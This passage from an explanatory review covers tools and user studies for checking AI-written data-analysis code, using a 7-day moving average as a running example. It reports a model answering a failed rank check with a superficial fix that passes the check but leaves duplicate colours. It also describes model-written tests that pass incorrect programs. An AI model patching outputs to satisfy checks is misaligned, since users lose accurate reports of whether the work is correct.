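| Case | Answer from a user who wants centred averages | Centred | Trailing, all seven days required | Trailing, over the days available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47.29 beside 4 January | accept | for | against | against |
| 47.29 beside 7 January | reject | no vote | against, dropped | against, dropped |

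The user doesn't have to calculate anything, and the pair makes it obvious that the user is choosing where to put the number. These two answers are enough to drop both trailing programs under pick's voting rule. The pair works only if the tool has identified how the candidates differ, and pick itself doesn't guarantee that its two cases will differ in only one feature.

Approving or rejecting one output also provides less information than choosing among several. If the three moving averages are equally likely, asking whether 4 January should be 47.29 provides 0.92 bits on average, while letting the user choose among all three outputs provides 1.58. The yes-or-no question may still be better if it prevents mistakes, but neither study tested that trade-off.

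A more serious limit is that participants in both studies didn't have to decide what they wanted. They worked from a description the researchers had written, and the researchers decided which answer was right. In TiCoder's study, they could also ask the interviewer to clarify the task. Most of the wrong candidates violated a clear request, as a date pattern that accepts 31 April does, so they were closer to coding errors than to misreadings. Someone who has typed "7-day moving average" without thinking about which days the window should cover has no description to compare a case with. The case may prompt them to choose, but these experiments didn't measure how well people make that choice.

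The participants were also mostly programmers. Only the temporal logic experiment tested people without training in the notation, and they still had to know some programming and Boolean logic. Spreadsheet users may find a row of their own data easier to judge than a string of a's and b's, because they know what the row refers to. But they may also be less careful than programmers about unusual cases.

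A case the user has approved can remain useful after the first program is finished. In TiCoder, approved tests stay with the code, and the system can rerun them whenever the code changes. If someone asks an AI system to revise a spreadsheet every month, an approved row for 31 December would serve as the same kind of test for each revision, provided the user still agrees with the answer they gave.

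## What can a tool show when a few output rows are not enough?

An approved row for 31 December can catch a mistake only if someone thought to check that date. Most people look at a few values and hope they are typical. In *Vibe Analysis* (2026), 18 people who work with data visualisation described how they check a language model's output. Eight look for visible errors, five spot-check a few data points, and five look at statistics such as the minimum and maximum.

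The chance that a spot check misses a mistake is easy to calculate. Suppose the mistake affects a share f of the rows, and the user looks at n rows chosen at random. Each row is unaffected with probability 1 − f, so the user sees no affected row at all with probability

(1 − f)^n.

| Share of rows affected | Chance that 20 random rows include none of them | Rows needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
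|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 12% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 2,995 |

Real spot checks are often worse than random ones, because people tend to look at the top of a table. In the column of centred averages that Wang and colleagues printed, the mistake probably affects only the last three of 366 rows. Checking 20 random rows would miss all three about 85% of the time, and checking the first 20 would always miss them.

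The formula also holds only if the user recognises a wrong value on sight. If the user recognises one only with probability r, the chance of missing the mistake rises to (1 − f·r)^n. For the error at the end of the year, r is high because an average of 24.29 looks odd beside a daily temperature of 48, but f is only 3/366. When the window is trailing instead of centred, f is close to 1, but r is close to 0 because 46.43 looks as sensible on 8 January as on 5 January. Looking at more rows barely helps with the wrong window, because someone who sees nothing odd in one row will probably see nothing odd in the next.

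Summary statistics can help a user find the December error. The 24.29 is probably the year's lowest average, so a user who checks the column's minimum would see it. But the minimum is the same for both windows.

To expose a rare error, a tool has to choose which rows to display, and to expose a wrong window, it has to display something besides the result. A distinguishing row can expose both kinds of error, but only if the tool has a second candidate program that disagrees with the first. Several tools instead try to help users check a single program.

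### Grouping values by pattern

A tool can show one line for each kind of value, however many rows contain it. A date format that occurs once in 10,000 rows then takes up as much of the screen as one that occurs 9,000 times. *CLX* (Jin, Cafarella and colleagues, 2019) did this for text such as phone numbers, names and addresses.

The tool describes each value as a pattern of character types, with the punctuation kept as it is. The number (734) 645-8397 becomes three digits in brackets, a space, three digits, a hyphen and four digits. The tool groups values that have the same pattern. The user clicks on the pattern that every value should have, and the tool writes a find-and-replace rule for each of the other patterns. It then lists the patterns in the output. In the paper's example, 10,000 phone numbers in mixed formats end up as a single pattern with a count of 10,000, so the user can confirm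 the format without reading every number. If row 10,000 contained a stray date like "February 15 2024", its pattern would appear on a separate line.

The rules also help with data that arrives later. Jin and colleagues describe an invented user, Bob, who formats his phone numbers with Excel's Flash Fill. After several rounds of checking, every number is right. He then applies the same transformation to another file, where "+1 724-285-5210" becomes "(1) 724-285", losing its last four digits. Bob had no way to foresee this because Flash Fill gave him no rule to read. With CLX, he could have read the list of patterns and seen that none begins with +1.

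Jin and colleagues tested CLX with nine computer science students who had a basic understanding of regular expressions. The students standardised phone numbers from a list of food and drink outlets around Times Square, in samples of 10, 100 and 300. Checking time grew by a factor of 1.3 with CLX and 11.4 with Flash Fill between the smallest sample and the largest. With Flash Fill, students took longer to find each mistake as they got closer to a perfect result. The formula predicts this, because every correction makes f smaller and the number of rows a user must search grows roughly as 1/f.

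The same students also answered questions about what each program would do with new inputs, and got nearly all of them right with CLX but fewer than half with Flash Fill. This is the best evidence that readable rules help people predict how a program will handle later data, though each figure comes from only a few students. Jin and colleagues measured time and understanding but don't report how many wrong values users of each tool left in the data.

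A pattern describes a value's form but not its meaning. If the user wants to turn day/month/year into month-day-year, the tool may change the slashes to hyphens but leave the day first. The correct and incorrect outputs both have two digits, two digits and four digits separated by hyphens, so the list of output patterns looks right either way. The user has to spot the mistake in the rule and pick another from the tool's suggestions. The tool's first guess was imperfect on about half of the 47 test tasks, but one repair was usually enough.

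CLX does no arithmetic, and even if it did, its display would be of little use for checking a moving average. If both programs require all seven days, the centred and trailing columns each contain six blanks and 360 decimal numbers, and the display would group the 24.29 with the other decimals. The group of blanks might at least prompt the user to ask what happens at the ends of the table.

### Splitting a calculation into columns

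People often break a long spreadsheet formula into helper columns, each with one intermediate result. *ColDeco* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) automates this with an Excel add-in. A language model writes the code for a new column, and the user checks it without seeing any code.

In one example, a user asks for a column of initials from people's first, middle and last names. The first few rows look fine, but the cells are empty for two of the 11 people, who have no middle name. The user clicks a button to split the column in two, with the first and middle initials in one part and the last initials in the other. The last initials are all there. Splitting the first and middle initials shows that only the middle ones are missing, so a missing middle name leaves the whole cell empty.

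ColDeco also picks out summary rows. It tags each value as missing, empty, true, positive or one of a few categories, where these apply. It then groups rows whose tags match in every column of the calculation, including hidden intermediate columns. The user sees one row from each group and a count of the others. The table of initials has two groups, nine people with a middle name and two without. In a table of 10,000 people, the group without middle names would still get its own summary row.

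Twenty-four people tested the tool, most of them experienced with both spreadsheets and programming. Each judged four generated columns, two correct and two with a bug in a small set of rows, with up to seven minutes per column. They had the summary rows and a description in words for all four columns, but helper columns for only two.

| Generated column | Right diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | Ran out of time |
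|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (48 attempts) | 43 | 4 | 1 |
| With a bug (48 attempts) | 20 | 12 | 16 |

Helper columns did not significantly improve these results. On one of the buggy tasks, only two of 12 people with helper columns reached the right diagnosis, compared with seven of 12 without them. That difference could be chance, but Ferdowsi and colleagues suggest a reason for it. The code was a chain of conditions with the bug in the last one, and users had to split the column four times to reach it, adding more columns to the screen each time. Those with helper columns were also less confident on this task, which was appropriate given their lower accuracy.

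Participants still liked the helper columns, rating them about 4.5 out of 5. Many found the summary rows confusing, and one said after using them, "I still don't know what it means." Several wanted the tool to explain how the groups differed. The researchers thought any such tool would obviously beat having none, so they didn't include a group working without ColDeco. The study therefore can't show whether people would have found fewer bugs in plain Excel.

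Displaying a transformation's steps as a workflow had a more encouraging result. In the PrepBench paper, Xu and colleagues asked 16 people with experience in data preparation to judge six transformations, four of them wrong. Participants saw half of the transformations as code and half as a workflow, a series of cards that each state one operation, its purpose and its settings. They judged 85.4% correctly as workflows and 72.9% as code. They were also more confident with workflows, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.6 for code. The difference in accuracy is six judgments out of 48 per format, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

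The cards are useful only if they match the code. When Xu and colleagues gave ten models correct code and asked them to translate it into a workflow, the best model succeeded 67.7% of the time. Most failed translations did not run at all, which is safer than showing the user a diagram of a different calculation.

For the moving average, a card is more promising than a helper column. It could show the size of the window and whether the window ends on the date or is centred on it, so the user could read these settings instead of working them out. ColDeco probably wouldn't split a pandas moving average into helper columns, because the average is a single built-in operation with no intermediate column. Its summary rows also wouldn't pick out the last days of December, because 24.29 gets the same tag as every other positive number. If the program had left those cells empty, they would have formed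 a separate group.

### Turning the request into checks

Users of helper columns and workflow cards must compare each step with the request themselves. *ViseGPT* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) automates that comparison. A language model reads the user's request and extracts conditions that the data should meet. These conditions cover a column's type, format, range, order, missing values, duplicates and forbidden values, and the relations between columns.

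The tool splits the script into steps, runs it on the user's test data or on data generated to fit the request, and checks the columns after each step. It displays the results in a chart beside the code, with a row for each step and a column for each column of data. Each rectangle in the chart is green if the data meets the conditions at that step and red if it doesn't. Clicking a red rectangle displays the failed checks and the data rows that failed them. The user can edit a check, or send the failures to the model and ask for a new script.

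In the paper's example, a sales table contains amounts such as "~50", where the tilde means "approximately". The script turns these into missing values, which spread to the running total and the prices. The chart turns red at the step where the missing values first appear, so the user doesn't have to work backwards from the last column.

The checks can also be wrong. The same request didn't specify a date format, so the tool assumed one and flagged the script for using another. The user was happy with the script's format and changed the check. A check derived from an unclear request is one more interpretation of it, but when the check and the script disagree, that alerts the user that the request left a choice open.

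Eighteen students each debugged four generated scripts, using ViseGPT for some and an ordinary chat with the same kind of model for the others. For each script, nine students used ViseGPT and nine used the chat.

| Mistake in the script | Repaired with ViseGPT | Repaired with chat |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the wrong length | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| A missing boundary between groups | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
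| Capital and small letters treated as different | 5 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Wrong rounding | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| All four | 31 of 36 | 13 of 36 |

This means people repaired many more errors, whether or not they also felt more confident. On the rounding task, two chat users gave up after one message because they read in the model's reply that the script was fine and saw nothing wrong themselves.

The conditions suited the tool, however. Participants knew they were debugging, and the requirements were clear, so the mistakes were coding errors rather than misreadings of the requirements. Zhu and colleagues chose mistakes that show up directly in the output, such as errors in format and range, and ViseGPT checks for these same kinds of mistakes. The chat model, a version of Llama 3, is far weaker than current ones, so the gap might be smaller today.

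The task with the lowest success rate shows how a script can pass a check and still be wrong. The script ranked five colours by their influence in a set of images, but it counted #FF0000 and #ff0000 as two colours, so some ranks went above five. ViseGPT flagged those ranks, and all nine participants saw the warning. Three found the cause and told the model to ignore capitalisation. The other six reported only that some ranks were above five, and the model tended to respond with superficial fixes, such as keeping only the first five rows, which satisfies the check but leaves the duplicate colours in the ranking.

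A worse problem arises when the same model writes the program and the checks. The plan, code and tests can then all share one mistaken interpretation and keep it through every revision. In *Passing Tests, Missing Semantics*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this interpretive lock-in. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a plan, a program and tests for each of 30 table transformations adapted from standard database queries.

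| Procedure | Programs that passed the model's own tests | Programs that matched the reference output |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Revision after failed tests | 29 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Revision after an audit against the request | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The zeros look worse than they are, because 18 of the 30 mismatches in the audited version were caused by column names or numerical precision that the request didn't specify. But 11 others concerned requirements that a reader could infer from the request, such as which rows to return, and those programs had also passed the model's tests.

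Liu and colleagues traced 52 broken requirements in the audited programs. No test covered 24 of them. The other 28 had a test that passed anyway, for example because it took the expected columns from the program itself, or because its data produced the same output from correct and incorrect programs. Passing many tests can therefore be weak evidence that a program is correct. *A Multi-Layer Testing Framework for Automated Data Quality Assurance* (2026) found a similar problem on a smaller scale. All 25 data tests that GPT-4.1-mini wrote could run, but 12 did not help detect anomalies.

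A model that treats "7-day moving average" as a trailing window will probably write a test for a trailing window, and the program will pass. If the user meant a different window, they could catch the mistake only by reading the test. Derived checks can catch the December error more easily, because an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it, whatever the window. A check that every average lies within the range of the year's daily temperatures would flag the 24.29, unless some day in 2020 was at least that cold.

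### Letting users edit the assumptions

Besides expressing an assumption as a test, a tool can describe it in words and let the user change it before any code exists. Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues built two systems that do this, described in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024). They had earlier watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT and a plugin that ran its code. In 36 of the 301 prompts, participants corrected an assumption the AI had made, and they often had to infer those assumptions from the code.

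One of the systems works in phases. It shows the columns it identifies as relevant, with assumptions and statistics for each, then a plan, then the code for the whole task. The other works step by step. For each small part of the task, it states its assumptions and actions, then writes and runs the code before moving on. In both, users can edit the assumptions and the code, inspect intermediate tables, and ask questions in a side panel without interrupting the main task.

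Eighteen people who regularly analyse data in Python tried both systems and a chat interface. The chat also listed its assumptions, but users couldn't edit them. The six tasks each contained two traps, such as missing revenue figures in a ranking of films by return on investment, and every system had failed every task in ten trial runs. Participants knew their job was to find the AI's mistakes. They told the researcher when they thought a result was right, and got a hint if it wasn't.

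| | Chat | Phases | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints needed because errors remained | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Tasks never completed correctly, out of 36 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Average time on completed tasks | 543 seconds | 658 seconds | 588 seconds |

In total, participants declared 31 of the 108 tasks finished while errors remained. The differences in hints and time were not significant. The study doesn't show that working step by step prevents some errors, but it had too few participants to rule that out. With both new systems, participants felt significantly more in control and found it significantly easier to check and correct the AI, though the system with phases also overwhelmed them with information.

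Some participants' comments suggest how editable assumptions could help. One said that when they couldn't edit the assumptions, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". Another noticed the genre "Unknown" in a column's statistics and changed the assumption about it before the program could count it as a real genre. But a participant who had looked at every step felt less need to check the final result, and so could miss a problem that appeared only when the steps were combined. The model's code also sometimes didn't reflect an edited assumption.

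The more recent *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* supports the same conclusion. It tested an interface for web-browsing agents that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to supporting evidence. Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the interface and 72.9% without it, a difference the researchers don't consider meaningful. But their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted was higher with the interface, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. A green tick marked each requirement the agent had assessed as met, even when that assessment was wrong. One participant reasoned that the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, so the result must be correct.

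An earlier study in the same paper compared three summaries of an agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of its steps and the most with a list of requirements and assumptions. This seems to conflict with PrepBench's good result for workflows, but the flowchart summarised what a web agent had done, while PrepBench's cards gave the exact settings of each operation. It is easier to disagree with a specific setting, such as "keep the first row for each attendee", than with an outline that looks reasonable.

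*MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) added a second AI agent that watches a data science agent. It summarises the logs at five levels of detail, flags steps that look suspicious, and suggests what to verify. If the user agrees, it writes a script to run the check. In a study with 15 people split among three conditions, those with MUSE took 17 minutes on average, 35% and 9% less time than the other two groups, and felt more confident in their results. Neither result shows that people accepted fewer wrong answers. *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization* (2026) separated the detection, review and repair of bad data into stages. This made it easier to see where a repair had failed, but didn't consistently fix more problems.

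An editable list of assumptions could expose a wrong window more directly than anything else here. If one line is "each average covers that day and the six before it", a user who wants centred averages can change it in a few seconds. But the model has to include that line, and models often fail to identify the choices that a request leaves open. An assumption about the last three days of the year is even less likely to appear. A program that slices past the end of the data and still divides by seven reflects no assumption, so the error could remain even if the list were complete.

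### Asking for the columns that reveal the choice

When the code went straight to a final answer, some participants in the study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues asked for extra output. One added a step to the plan that printed a few groups to check by hand, and another had the program display other relevant columns beside the result.

The user of a moving average can do the same in any chatbot, by asking for the first day, the last day and the number of days in each window. A trailing program, and a centred one that makes the likely mistake in December, would then give rows like these:

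| Program | Date | First day in window | Last day in window | Days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing | 8 January | 2 January | 8 January | 7 | 46.43 |
| Centred, always divides by seven | 5 January | 2 January | 8 January | 7 | 46.43 |
| Centred, always divides by seven | 30 December | 27 December | 31 December | 5 | 30.57 |
| Centred, always divides by seven | 31 December | 28 December | 31 December | 4 | 24.29 |

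The dates show the window in every row. In the formula, they raise r for an error whose f was already close to 1, so a user who knows which days they want needs only one row from the middle of the year. A user who has never thought about which days the window should cover may also wonder why the window for 8 January ends on 8 January.

The user can find the rare error by sorting on the count of days, which brings the three incomplete windows to the top. There the user can see that 31 December has only four days and check the division. This works whether the table has 366 rows or 10,000.

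The extra columns have to come from the same window that the program averages. A model could easily write separate code for these columns that prints the intended dates while the average covers different ones. Averaging the listed days by hand for one row is enough to catch this.
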